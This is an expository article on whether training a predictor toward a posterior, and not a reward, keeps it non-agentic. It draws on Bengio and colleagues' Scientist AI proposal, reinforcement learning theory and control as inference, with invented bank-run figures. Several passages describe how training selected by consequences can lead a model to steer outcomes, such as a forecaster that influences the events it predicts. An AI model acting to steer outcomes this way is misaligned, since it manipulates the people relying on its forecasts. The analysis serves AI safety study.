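# Posterior matching and reward maximization: does a target that ignores consequences make an AI non-agentic?

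## Two training targets: a posterior and a reward

To train a machine learning system, a developer chooses a numerical score, runs the system on many examples, and changes its internal parameters to improve the score. Much of modern AI uses two kinds of score. Posterior matching trains a system to state the probabilities that a body of evidence supports, while reward maximization trains a system to act in ways that produce good results.

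The same neural network can be trained toward either target. In posterior matching, a set of starting beliefs and a fixed body of data determine the right answer before the system has given any. In reward maximization, the right answer also depends on how the world reacts to the system's outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases much of the safety case for Scientist AI, a design from the Montréal nonprofit LawZero, on this difference.

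### The posterior and log loss

Consider a bank supervisor who wants to know how likely a bank of a certain type is to suffer a run, a rush of depositors to withdraw their money. The supervisor has records of 1,000 past cases. Nobody published a forecast about any of these banks, and 100 of them suffered a run. (These figures, like all the others about banks below, are invented, and the results are arithmetic on them.)

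Before opening the records, the supervisor has some view of how common runs are. The prior expresses that view as a probability for each possible run rate. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data, which here are the records. It multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the data if that rate were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the average rate under the posterior is 101/1,002, or about 0.1008. Other moderate priors would change the third decimal place, so the estimate is 0.10.

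The prior matters more when there is little data or when the candidates are whole theories instead of single rates. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, favor a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of a theory, so 10 extra bits cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. To answer a question, one averages the predictions of all the theories, each weighted by its posterior probability. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive.

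Nobody can list every theory about banks, so a developer trains a neural network to approximate the average. The usual score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a model that gave a bank run a probability of 0.10 gets a penalty of 2.30 if the run happens and 0.11 if it doesn't. Average log loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. If the true probability is 0.10, the average penalty is 0.325 for a forecast of 0.10, 0.346 for 0.05 and 0.362 for 0.20. In general, for a true probability p and a forecast q, the slope of the average penalty with respect to q is −p/q + (1−p)/(1−q), which is zero only at q = p.

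Scores with this property are called "strictly proper". In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea to meteorology, where Glenn Brier in 1950 looked for a way to grade forecasters that a dishonest one could not game. Waghmare and Ziegel's definition compares many possible forecasts against a single distribution of outcomes, which stays fixed as the forecast varies. This is a safe assumption for rain, but it may not be for bank runs, because a forecast of a run can lead depositors to withdraw their money.

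Minimizing log loss on the 1,000 records alone would give exactly 100/1,000, with no trace of the prior. One way to bring the prior in is to train on simulated problems. The developer draws a problem from the prior, generates data for it, shows the model part of the data and scores its prediction of the rest, then repeats this with a fresh problem. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced networks of this sort, which approximate the posterior predictive for any prior that a developer can sample from. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state the general result. Write θ for the unknown feature of the problem (here, the run rate), D for the data, x for the question and y for the answer. The model q with the lowest average log loss is then

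q(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

which is the weighted average just described, with p(θ | D) as the posterior. This is the first training target. Everything on the right-hand side is settled once the prior and the data are.

The formula holds for any kind of network, but whether a real network reaches the posterior has to be tested. Agarwal and colleagues did this with puzzles whose posterior is known. In one, each puzzle was a secret one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and the model saw the pairs one at a time. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, so the correct posterior for an unseen input gives each of them 0.2. The training set held 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so memorization cannot explain the results. On inputs it had not yet seen in the sequence, a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, came within 0.0008 nats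 of the exact posterior (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical). Plain feed-forward networks of matched capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. A network can therefore come very close to the posterior, at least on small problems, but training toward it does not guarantee this. For questions about the open world, nobody can compute the exact posterior to check against, and Bengio and colleagues treat it as an ideal that a network approaches as computing power grows.

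### Reward and return

Now give part of the supervisor's job to a different sort of system. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to each situation. The environment is whatever responds to those actions. After each action the policy receives a reward, a number by which the developer marks how good the result was. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole task, and since chance usually plays some part, training aims at the average, the expected return. The second training target is

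best π = the policy π with the highest E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T | π, W]

where π is a policy, W the environment, R₁ to R_T the rewards at each step and E the average over chance. The environment's response to the policy's own actions sits inside the quantity to be maximized. The posterior formula has no counterpart to it, because D was complete before the model answered anything.

Suppose the policy makes one announcement about a bank, "safe" or "at risk", and gets a reward of 1 if no run follows and 0 if one does. After "safe", the probability of a run stays at 0.10. After "at risk", it rises to 0.5 in world A, where depositors panic at the warning, and falls to 0.02 in world B, where the warning brings a rescue.

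| | Expected reward for "safe" | Expected reward for "at risk" | Best announcement | Estimate from the old records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0.90 | 0.50 | "safe" | 0.10 |
| World B | 0.90 | 0.98 | "at risk" | 0.10 |

The best policy flips between the two worlds, but the posterior estimate stays the same. The best announcement also depends little on the bank's condition. In world A, it would still be "safe" for a shakier bank with a run risk of 0.30, as long as a warning raised the risk to 0.5.

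The old records contain no warnings, so they cannot show which world this is. A developer who assigned world A probability w would prefer a warning only if w were below 1/6, where the expected reward of a warning, 0.98 − 0.48w, equals 0.90. Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a policy, more often resolves the question by trial. The policy issues some warnings, runs follow or they don't, and each update makes the announcement that earned more reward more frequent. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues contrast a reward-maximizing agent, which alters the real world to increase its reward, with their proposed model, which improves its score by changing only its own parameters.

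A reward can encourage steering even if it scores accuracy, as the log loss does, rather than calm. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to predict the result. He can predict a loss and then throw the game. His score depends only on accuracy, but he can improve it by changing the result, because the game comes after his forecast and he plays in it. The supervisor's 1,000 outcomes had all happened already, so no forecast could affect them.

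### Observing and intervening

Predicting what a warning would do is harder than reading a frequency off the records. Suppose another archive did contain warnings, and 40% of the banks with a warning suffered a run. Supervisors mostly warned about banks that were already weak, so the 40% reflects both the effect of the warning and the weakness that prompted it. If warnings were issued to banks picked at random, a warning would not be evidence that a bank was weak. Researchers on causation write do(·) for setting a variable from outside. In that archive P(run | warning) is 0.40, while P(run | do(warning)) is 0.5 in world A and 0.02 in world B. Bengio and colleagues apply this notation to forecasts. Conditioning on data changes only beliefs, but releasing a prediction is an act, which they write as an intervention on the released value. It may alter the probabilities of later events but never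 those of past ones.

### Independent of consequences, in what sense?

People who call a predictor indifferent to consequences may have any of several things in mind, and the bank example pulls them apart.

They may mean its target. A target is consequence-independent if it stays the same whatever happens after the answer is given, as the estimate of 0.10 does. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on AI systems confined to answering questions, uses "consequence-blind" for a predictor that ignores the effects of its own prediction when choosing what to predict. Such a predictor has one valid answer because it treats the rest of the world as constant.

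They may also mean that its answers are not about consequences, which does not follow. If the supervisor's prior gives worlds A and B an even chance, the posterior is also even, because the old records are equally probable in both. The probability of a run given do(warning) is then the average of 0.5 and 0.02, which is 0.26. This is a forecast of an action's effect, yet the prior and the records determine it just as they determine the 0.10. If the supervisor then issues a warning and a run follows, 0.26 is still the correct answer for the old data. Adding the event to the records gives a new posterior, in which the probability of world A rises to about 0.96 and the forecast for the next warning to about 0.48. Bengio and colleagues handle observations made after release in this way, allowing them into the data for a later training run but not feeding them back into the current one. They also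 distinguish predicting consequences from being selected for them, and allow only the former in training.

The training signal is a separate matter. It is whatever changes the parameters or decides which version of a model is kept. Suppose a developer trains ten models on the 1,000 records with ordinary log loss, releases each one's forecasts in a different city, and keeps the model whose city had the fewest runs. All ten had the posterior as their target, but the developer chose among them by the effects of their forecasts. If the ten differ in small errors, that choice favors errors that calm depositors. This is why Bengio and colleagues' requirement on training covers the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model as well as the loss and the updates. The reverse mismatch is also possible. A policy that learns only from a fixed archive of other people's announcements gets no signal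 from its own, but the training still pushes it toward whichever announcement prevents runs.

### Two questions

An agentic system, in the sense used here, chooses its outputs for the sake of the outcomes they bring about. There is a quick argument that training a predictor on a target that ignores consequences makes it non-agentic. Bengio and colleagues (2025) define a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. On their account, a classifier trained with log likelihood has no such preference, because its objective follows from the observations alone.

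Their own counterexample complicates this. They say that a classifier that artificially puts twice as much weight on one class does have a preference. In the bank example, a log loss that counts every run double is lowest at a forecast of 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, instead of 0.10. That target is biased, but it is the same in world A and world B, and nothing that happens after the forecast can change it. So a target can be independent of consequences and still involve what they count as a preference. Whether a bias toward forecasting runs amounts to caring about runs is open to dispute, but it looks more like miscalibration than planning.

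A target describes where training would end if it succeeded completely. Real training stops short of that, and the target does not determine what the network computes internally at that point. Bengio and colleagues concede that a posterior target alone is not enough to prevent implicit agency, their term for goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified, so they add requirements on the training process.

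Using a predictor can erode the difference between the two targets. If the supervisor publishes forecasts for a year and then retrains on that year's records, the new data come from banks whose depositors had already read the old forecasts. The new target is still a posterior, but the model's earlier forecasts have influenced the evidence behind it. The difference can also erode without retraining, if someone asks the predictor for the risk of a run after each possible announcement and always makes the announcement with the lowest risk. With an even prior over the two worlds, the risk is 0.10 after "safe" and 0.26 after the other announcement, so they would announce "safe" every time. The predictor still matches its posterior exactly, but together with the rule for choosing announcements it forms a policy.

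## How reinforcement learning was set apart from supervised learning, 1990s to 2020

Psychologists separated learning to predict from learning to act before computer scientists did. In Pavlov's classical conditioning, a dog heard a metronome and then got food whether or not it salivated, so all it could learn was to expect the food. In instrumental conditioning, the animal gets food only if it behaves in a certain way. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, links classical conditioning to prediction algorithms and instrumental conditioning to control algorithms, though Sutton and Barto note that most real experiments involve both kinds of conditioning. They recall that they began in 1979 with the idea of "a learning system that wants something". Most earlier researchers had moved on from that idea to other topics, including supervised learning, which is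 training on examples that come with the right answer. Posterior matching on the 1,000 bank records is supervised learning, since each record pairs a bank with what happened to it.

### Two ways to draw the line

In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, a chapter from the early 2000s, Barto and Dietterich describe supervised learning as drawing inputs x from a fixed probability distribution D(x). Something outside the learner assigns an output y to each input, and the aim is to find a function with the lowest expected loss over D(x). They compare reinforcement learning to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a good signal. The signal indicator rates the current spot, but it doesn't show where the best spot is or which way to walk. There is no fixed D(x), because the walker chooses the next x. The walker also only needs to find one good place, not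 predict the signal everywhere. In the bank example, a model that put the expected reward of "safe" at 0.6 and of a warning at 0.3 would be badly wrong about world A, where the true values are 0.90 and 0.50, but it would still pick the best announcement.

The lecture slide *Contrast with Supervised Learning* distinguishes the two only by the distribution of examples, which is fixed in supervised learning and "policy dependent" in reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto give more weight to the feedback. Supervised learning uses instructive feedback, which gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did. Reinforcement learning uses evaluative feedback, which rates the action the learner took but doesn't show whether another would have been better.

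Barto and Dietterich also consider whether each kind of task can be rewritten as the other. Any supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task by giving a higher reward for a smaller loss, although this makes the problem harder. They see no general way to do the reverse, because a reward doesn't show which action is best.

These criteria usually go together, because a system that learns by trial and error collects its own data and receives a score instead of the correct answer. To find out which one matters for agency, we need to separate them, and the mathematics of training shows where this can be done.

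### The policy gradient

Take the supervisor's announcements again, with the same invented figures. A policy warns with probability p and otherwise announces "safe". In world A its expected reward is 0.90(1 − p) + 0.50p, which is 0.90 − 0.40p, so the slope with respect to p is −0.40. In world B the expected reward is 0.90 + 0.08p and the slope is +0.08. A developer who doesn't know which world this is can't compute the slope, but can estimate it by trial. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a family of rules for this under the name REINFORCE. In the simplest version, each trial changes the parameter in proportion to

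reward × ∇ ln(probability that the policy gave to the action it took)

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the parameter. For a warning, the slope of ln p is 1/p. For "safe", the slope of ln(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p). The policy warns a fraction p of the time, so in world A the average of this expression is

p × 0.50 × 1/p − (1 − p) × 0.90 × 1/(1 − p) = 0.50 − 0.90 = −0.40

which is the true slope, obtained without any model of how depositors behave. Dividing by the probability keeps an announcement from gaining ground merely because the policy makes it often. Williams proved the general version, that the average update points in a direction in which expected reward increases.

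Only the difference between the rewards matters here. If the developer subtracts the same baseline from both, say 0.7, the average is still −0.40, although a well-chosen baseline can greatly speed up learning. Barto and Dietterich point out that in supervised learning each labeled example has its own gradient, while in reinforcement learning the gradient depends on the relative rewards of two or more actions.

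Most tasks take several steps, and early actions change later situations. Let τ be one complete run of the task, with situations s_t, actions a_t and return G(τ), and let θ be the policy's parameters. The probability of τ is the probability of the first situation multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability π_θ(a_t | s_t) of the action and the environment's probability of the next situation. The expected return is the sum, over all possible runs, of each run's probability times its return.

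To find the slope of that sum, use the fact that the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms in it don't contain θ, so their slopes are zero. This leaves

∇(expected return) = E over τ ~ π_θ of [ G(τ) × Σ_t ∇ ln π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Here, for comparison, is the direction in which log loss on N fixed examples moves the same network:

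−∇(log loss) = (1/N) × Σ_i ∇ ln π_θ(y_i | x_i)

Both formulas raise the log probability of certain outputs. In the policy gradient, the situations and outputs come from running the current policy, written τ ~ π_θ, so every update changes the data for the next one. Each output is weighted by G(τ), which depends on what happened in the run. In the log loss formula, the situations come from an archive, the outputs are the recorded answers, and all the answers have equal weight.

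Williams had assumed for his main theorem that the environment picks each input independently of what came before, so the network's outputs could affect its reward but not its next input. He then extended the rule to episodes of several steps with one reward at the end. The general difficulty, as Sutton and Barto describe it, is that a change in the policy also changes how often each situation comes up, by an amount that depends on an unknown environment. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, showed how to write the gradient so that experience is enough to estimate it. In the textbook's notation,

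∇(expected return) ∝ Σ_s μ(s) Σ_a q(s, a) ∇π_θ(a | s)

where μ(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in situation s and q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there. The slope of μ doesn't appear. That does not mean training ignores the policy's influence on later situations. An action that leads somewhere better has a higher q, and the update makes it more frequent for that reason. With this result, Sutton and colleagues proved for the first time that a method of this type, with any differentiable function (such as a neural network) as the policy, converges to a policy that is at least locally optimal.

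A developer can change the source of the data without changing the weight, or the weight without changing the source. Researchers have done both.

### Policy-dependent data, fixed answers

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. Its simplest form, behavioral cloning, is supervised learning on the expert's recorded actions. Barto and Dietterich use the example of a car. A good driver's records pair each position on the road with a steering action, but they include only positions that a good driver gets into. Even a clone that is 99.99% correct on those positions will sooner or later make a mistake and let its right wheels leave the road, and it can then crash because its training doesn't cover what to do next.

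Such errors compound. Suppose a drive has T steps, each step off the road adds 1 to the loss, and the clone errs with probability ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path. An error at step t can leave the car off the road for all T − t + 1 remaining steps, so the expected loss is at most about εT(T + 1)/2. With 1,000 steps (an invented length) and an error rate of 0.0001, that is a loss of about 50 per drive, against 0.1 if each error affected only one step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a general bound of T²ε on the clone's extra loss, which also allows for errors that bunch up early in the drive.

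Their alternative, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's own drives.
2. Let the current policy drive and record the positions it gets into. In the general version, the expert also takes the controls some of the time, and less often as the rounds go on.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right at each of those positions.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

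At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. If the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT, some policy in the sequence loses at most uTε_N plus a constant more than the expert. The term u is the most that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over right afterwards, and ε_N is the lowest average error any policy of the chosen type could have on the collected data. If an expert can always recover within five steps, u is 5, and with the numbers above the main term is half a lost step. On a cliff road, where one wrong turn ends the drive, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic. In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues found that cloning did not improve with more laps of expert data, because the laps were too alike, while DAgger produced a policy that stayed on the track.

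DAgger's data are fully policy-dependent, since the policy's driving determines which positions are recorded. Yet the target at each position is the expert's action, which doesn't depend on how the car got there or what happens to it afterwards. If training instead rewarded the policy for its average accuracy on the positions it reached, the gradient of that accuracy would have one term for changing the answers at given positions and another for changing which positions come up. DAgger's retraining uses only the term for the answers. A policy gradient would include both, and it could teach the car to drive into a ditch and stay there, because the expert's action in a ditch is always "brake" and is easy to predict. Validation could reintroduce the problem if the developer picked whichever policy scored best on its own positions.

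Active learning belongs here too. The learner may pick which question to have answered next, but its choice doesn't change the answer to any question.

### Fixed data, scored by consequences

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that learn from a fixed dataset of situations, actions, rewards and next situations. Some other policy produced the data, and the learner can't try actions of its own. The goal is still to maximize expected return.

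Suppose a previous supervisor chose at random which banks to warn, and left records of 500 warnings and 500 "safe" announcements. In world B, 10 of the warned banks and 50 of the others suffered a run. The average reward is 0.98 for warnings and 0.90 for "safe" announcements, so offline training favors warnings. In world A, 250 of the warned banks suffered a run, and offline training favors "safe" announcements. The new policy influenced none of these records, yet training produces a different policy in each world.

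A developer can also use the archive to estimate the reward of a policy that behaves differently from the old supervisor, by weighting each record by the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old supervisor's. For a policy that warns 90% of the time, each old warning counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each "safe" 0.2 times, which gives the correct figure of 0.972 in world B. If the old supervisor had warned only 1% of banks, each warning would count 90 times, and the estimate would depend mostly on about ten records. Levine and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty of the offline setting. A policy has to depart from the recorded behavior to improve on it, but the further it departs, the less information the records provide about it.

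The archive closed before the new policy made any announcements, yet training still favored announcements because of their effects. Cutting off feedback from a system's own outputs is not enough to prevent this.

### The two-by-two table

| | Fixed answers | Outputs scored by their consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Data fixed in advance** | Log loss on old records, behavioral cloning | Offline reinforcement learning |
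| **Policy-dependent data** | DAgger, active learning | REINFORCE with live trials, contextual bandits |

Whether the training data depends on the policy being trained does not separate reinforcement learning from supervised learning, because DAgger, a supervised method, uses such data, while offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset. Retraining a forecaster on outcomes that its own forecasts influenced does not fit the table well, because the recorded answers also depend on the model.

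Contextual bandits are a borderline case in their cell. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In an exercise in Sutton and Barto, a player faces one of two machines, chosen at random each time. The first and second levers pay out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 on the low-paying machine, and 0.9 and 0.8 on the high-paying one. A player who can't tell the machines apart wins half the time with either lever. A player who can tell them apart wins 55% of the time by pulling the second lever on the low-paying machine and the first on the high-paying one. The choice of lever doesn't affect which machine comes next, so the situations come from a fixed distribution, as in supervised learning. But the player learns only what the chosen lever paid, so the record of rewards depends on the policy. The supervisor's one-shot announcements have this form, and so do the tasks in Williams's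 main theorem.

### Which axis bears on agency

The table's columns bear on agency because they show whether training selects outputs for their effects. When training scores outputs by their consequences, it weights each action by what followed, so actions become more common in the policy because of their effects. When the answers are fixed, the effects have no weight. The rows show which situations the system practices in. This matters a lot for whether the car stays on the road, but DAgger's extra practice does not train the policy to prefer one position to another.

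The time span the score covers also matters. Sutton and Barto name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two main features of reinforcement learning, and a bandit problem has only the first. Training on a bandit problem can favor an action for its immediate reward, but not for leading to higher rewards later.

Using rewards does not by itself put a method in the right-hand column. Suppose a developer trains a forecaster with REINFORCE on the 1,000 old bank records, using negative log loss as the reward. This is reinforcement learning by any textbook definition, and the best forecast is still 0.10 in both worlds. If the developer instead gives the same reward for published forecasts of next year's runs, the forecaster, like the footballer who can throw the game, can influence the outcome that determines its reward.

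Training on fixed answers doesn't guarantee a system without goals. A clone of a careful driver steers around obstacles because the driver did, and from the outside this looks like wanting to avoid them. The two methods differ in where the skill comes from. A cloned policy mostly gets its strategies from the people it copies, while training on consequences can find strategies that nobody demonstrated, including unwanted ones. Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which learned from the results of games, played certain positions in ways that human experts later adopted. Barto and Dietterich cite it as evidence that reinforcement learning can surpass the best human expert.

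Reinforcement learning and supervised learning can be hard to tell apart from the loss function alone. Barto and Dietterich acknowledge that modern formulations blur some of the distinctions they draw, and *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) makes that overlap its thesis. Return-conditioned sequence models, which learn to continue a record that begins with a high score, blur the distinction further.

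A developer could take the archive of 500 warnings and 500 "safe" announcements, delete every record in which a run followed, and clone what is left with ordinary log loss. In world B, 490 warnings and 450 "safe" announcements remain, so the clone warns 52% of the time. In world A, 250 warnings and 450 "safe" announcements remain, so it warns 36% of the time. Every training step is supervised learning, but by deleting records the developer has already selected the announcements by their consequences. If the clone then makes the next 1,000 announcements and the developer filters and clones again, the share of warnings rises further in world B and falls further in world A. The 52% is also the posterior probability that the old supervisor had issued a warning, given that no run followed.

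## Reward maximization rewritten as posterior inference, 1960 to 2020

Filtering the archive and cloning what was left produced a policy by conditioning on a good outcome. Control theorists and machine learning researchers have been working toward the same idea since 1960. To get a good policy, one can invent an observation, "the outcome was good", and compute the posterior over actions given it. This approach is called control as inference, and it lets a developer truthfully describe a goal-seeking system as one that approximates a posterior.

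### Estimating and steering

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published the filter that now bears his name, a method for estimating the state of a moving system from noisy readings. He noticed that its equations also solve a steering problem. Imagine a boat that drifts at random. A navigator estimates its position from noisy readings, and Σ is the variance of the estimate. A helmsman tries to hold the boat at a buoy without wasting fuel, and starting a distance x from the buoy adds ½Vx² to the expected cost of the trip. In continuous time, the two quantities obey

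dΣ/dt = N − MΣ²

−dV/dt = Q − SV²

where N is the strength of the drift, M the precision of the readings, Q the cost of being away from the buoy and S a measure of how cheaply the rudder moves the boat. The equations have the same form, but the minus sign in front of dV/dt means that the helmsman's calculation starts at the end of the trip and runs backward. If N and Q are 4 and M and S are 1, both quantities settle at 2.

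Kalman's result holds for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, and it proved hard to extend. Todorov (2008), in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, argued that its pairing of V with Σ is an artifact of that special case. A high V means that being far from the buoy is expensive, while a high variance means that being far away is plausible, so V ought to correspond to 1/Σ. With that change, he could state a relationship that also holds for many nonlinear systems:

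probability of the future readings, given the current state ∝ exp(−cost still to come from that state)

In one of his simple cases, the controller directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. It minimizes the expected cost of that state plus the KL divergence between the chosen probabilities and the ones that would hold if it did nothing. Suppose a bank left alone is equally likely to end the year sound, at a cost of 0, or weak, at a cost of 2. The best choice is to raise the probability of "sound" to 0.88. The KL divergence is then 0.33 and the expected cost of the state is 0.24, for a total of 0.57, compared with 1 for doing nothing.

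An estimation problem with no controller gives the same answer. Suppose a sensor reads zero with probability exp(−cost), which is 1 for a sound bank and 0.135 for a weak one. If it reads zero, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.068), or 0.88, that the bank is sound. The sensor is imaginary, and its zero encodes the supervisor's preference for sound banks. Todorov also showed that control problems are the larger class, and that only some of them have a matching estimation problem of this kind.

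Attias had earlier applied the idea to planning in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (2003). He treated actions as hidden variables with a prior and computed their posterior given that the system reaches a goal state within a set number of steps. If the supervisor's goal is "no run" and the two announcements have equal prior probability, the posterior probability of a warning in world B is 52%, the same as for the clone.

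Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) surveys other routes to similar formulas and puts them into a single framework, whose derivation takes only a few steps. Kappen worked in continuous time with diffusion processes. Ziebart and colleagues inferred people's rewards from their behavior, using a model in which better actions are exponentially more probable.

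### Conditioning on "optimal"

Suppose someone must choose between two options. Option A pays 1 for certain. Option B pays 3 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The average payoff of B is 0.75, so an ordinary reward maximizer picks A every time. (These payoffs are invented too.)

The first step adds a yes-or-no variable called "optimal" to the model, with a probability proportional to exp(reward). Subtracting the largest possible reward first keeps this probability from exceeding 1 and doesn't change the answer. The probability of "optimal" is then exp(3 − 3) = 1 for a payoff of 3, exp(−2) = 0.135 for a payoff of 1, and exp(−3) = 0.050 for a payoff of 0.

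The next step is to condition on "optimal". Because the prior weights are equal, we can count 1,000 trials of each option and mark trials "optimal" at those rates. About 135 of the A trials are marked. All 250 winning B trials are marked, along with about 37 of the 750 losing ones, which makes about 287. B accounts for 287 of the 422 marked trials, so the posterior picks B with probability 0.68.

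For a task with several steps, the same calculation applies to complete runs:

p(τ | optimal) ∝ p(τ) × exp(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

where p(τ) is the probability of run τ under the prior policy and the environment. If the environment has no randomness, this behaves well, since the runs with the highest return become the most probable.

When outcomes are random, conditioning changes their probabilities as well as the choice of action. B wins 25% of the time, but wins make up 250 of the 287 stamped B trials, or 87%. In the posterior, the chooser picks B more often and also wins more often with it. Levine describes this as an assumption that the agent has some control over the dynamics. That assumption is true in Todorov's problems, where the controller can shift the odds and incurs a penalty for doing so, but someone who picks option B cannot shift them.

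### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's correction is to look for the closest match to the posterior among the distributions that a real policy could produce. Let q(τ) be the distribution of runs when policy π acts in the real environment. The KL divergence from q to the posterior is the average, over runs drawn from q, of ln q(τ) − ln p(τ | optimal). Both distributions contain the probability of the first situation and the environment's probabilities for each next situation, so these cancel. What remains is

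KL = ln Z − E over τ ~ q of Σ_t [ R_t − ln π(a_t | s_t) + ln p₀(a_t | s_t) ]

where p₀ is the prior over actions and Z is a constant that makes the posterior add up to 1. If the prior is even, its term is also a constant. Minimizing the divergence is then the same as maximizing

E over τ ~ q of Σ_t [ R_t + H(π(· | s_t)) ]

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. This is expected reward plus entropy, the objective of what researchers call maximum entropy reinforcement learning. If the prior is a pretrained language model instead of an even spread, the same formula describes KL-penalized fine-tuning, and GFlowNets, which sample objects in proportion to a reward, have a closely related target.

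For a single choice, the policy with the highest sum of expected reward and entropy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(expected reward). It picks option B with probability e^0.75/(e^0.75 + e^1), or 0.44. Its expected reward is 0.89 and its entropy is 0.69, which total 1.58. The policy that picks B 68% of the time totals 1.46, and always picking A totals 1.00 because its entropy is zero.

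Even the best policy diverges from the posterior by 0.56 nats, because reducing the divergence would require changing how often B wins, which no policy can do.

The two calculations differ in the order of two operations. Exact conditioning exponentiates each payoff and then averages, so B counts as ln(0.25e³ + 0.75), or 1.75. With the dynamics fixed, averaging comes first and B counts as 0.75. In tasks with several steps the same difference appears at every step:

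exact conditioning: Q(s, a) = R + ln E[exp V(s′)]

dynamics fixed: Q(s, a) = R + E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a) is a smoothed version of the highest Q. In both cases the policy is exp(Q − V). With exact conditioning, one very good outcome can dominate the average even if disaster is much more likely.

### Low temperature

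Dividing all rewards by a number α, called the temperature, before exponentiating them makes the objective expected reward plus α times entropy. As α approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes, leaving ordinary reward maximization. The table gives the probability of picking option B.

| Temperature α | Exact conditioning | Dynamics fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.27 |
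| 0.1 | nearly 1 | 0.08 |

Lowering the temperature would not close the gap between 0.68 and 0.44, because it brings the fixed-dynamics policy closer to always picking A, which is correct, and the exact posterior closer to always picking B. Even if B paid 3 with a probability of only one in a million, exact conditioning at a temperature of 0.1 would favor it over A by about 485 to 1.

Someone who asks a predictor "given that things went well, what did I do?" and follows the answer can mistake luck for a good choice. A person who won a lottery almost certainly bought a ticket, but that is no reason to buy one. Ziebart and colleagues encountered this problem while inferring rewards from behavior in random environments, and fixed it with a causal version of the maximum entropy principle. Levine shows that their algorithm is identical to the one obtained by holding the environment's dynamics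 fixed during inference.

Levine describes another way to recover ordinary reward maximization besides lowering the temperature. The method, by Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, solves a sequence of maximum entropy problems and eventually reaches the standard solution. In the example, if each round's policy serves as the prior for the next, every round multiplies the odds of B by e^−0.25. After ten rounds the probability of B is 0.08, the same as at a temperature of 0.1.

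### Why cloning the good records gives 0.68

Training a real policy on real records does not avoid the luck problem. Suppose a developer keeps each trial with the stamping probabilities above and trains a clone on the kept trials with log loss. The clone picks B with probability 0.68, even though B wins 25% of the time in the real world. If she collects new trials from the clone and repeats the procedure, it picks B more than 99.9% of the time by the tenth round.

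The two objectives differ because KL divergence is asymmetric. Log loss averages over the kept records, which include many lucky wins. The derivation with fixed dynamics averages over runs that the policy produces, where luck occurs at its true rate. The first average can be computed from the kept records alone, while the second requires either policy-dependent data or a good model of the environment.

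Levine gives another case where the direction matters. An action is a number on a line, −1 and +1 earn a high reward, 0 earns a low one, and the policy must be a distribution with a single peak. Log loss on the high-reward actions centers the policy on 0, the worst action. The reverse direction favors a policy centered near one of the two good actions. Posterior matching with log loss can therefore produce a different policy from reward maximization written as inference, even with the same posterior, when the policy can't match that posterior exactly.

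### A "posterior" that isn't a belief

So far the environment has been known, but a reinforcement learner usually has to discover how its environment works. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) raise their objection for this case in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. Their test problem has N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, depending on which of two worlds the learner is in. The other actions give slightly less than 1. The learner knows everything except the sign of action 2's reward.

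The sensible strategy is to try action 2 once, then keep choosing it if the reward is +2 and return to action 1 if the reward is −2. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure regret, the total reward lost compared with someone who knew from the start which world they were in. This strategy has a regret of 0 in the good world and 3 in the bad one, which averages 1.5 if the worlds are equally likely.

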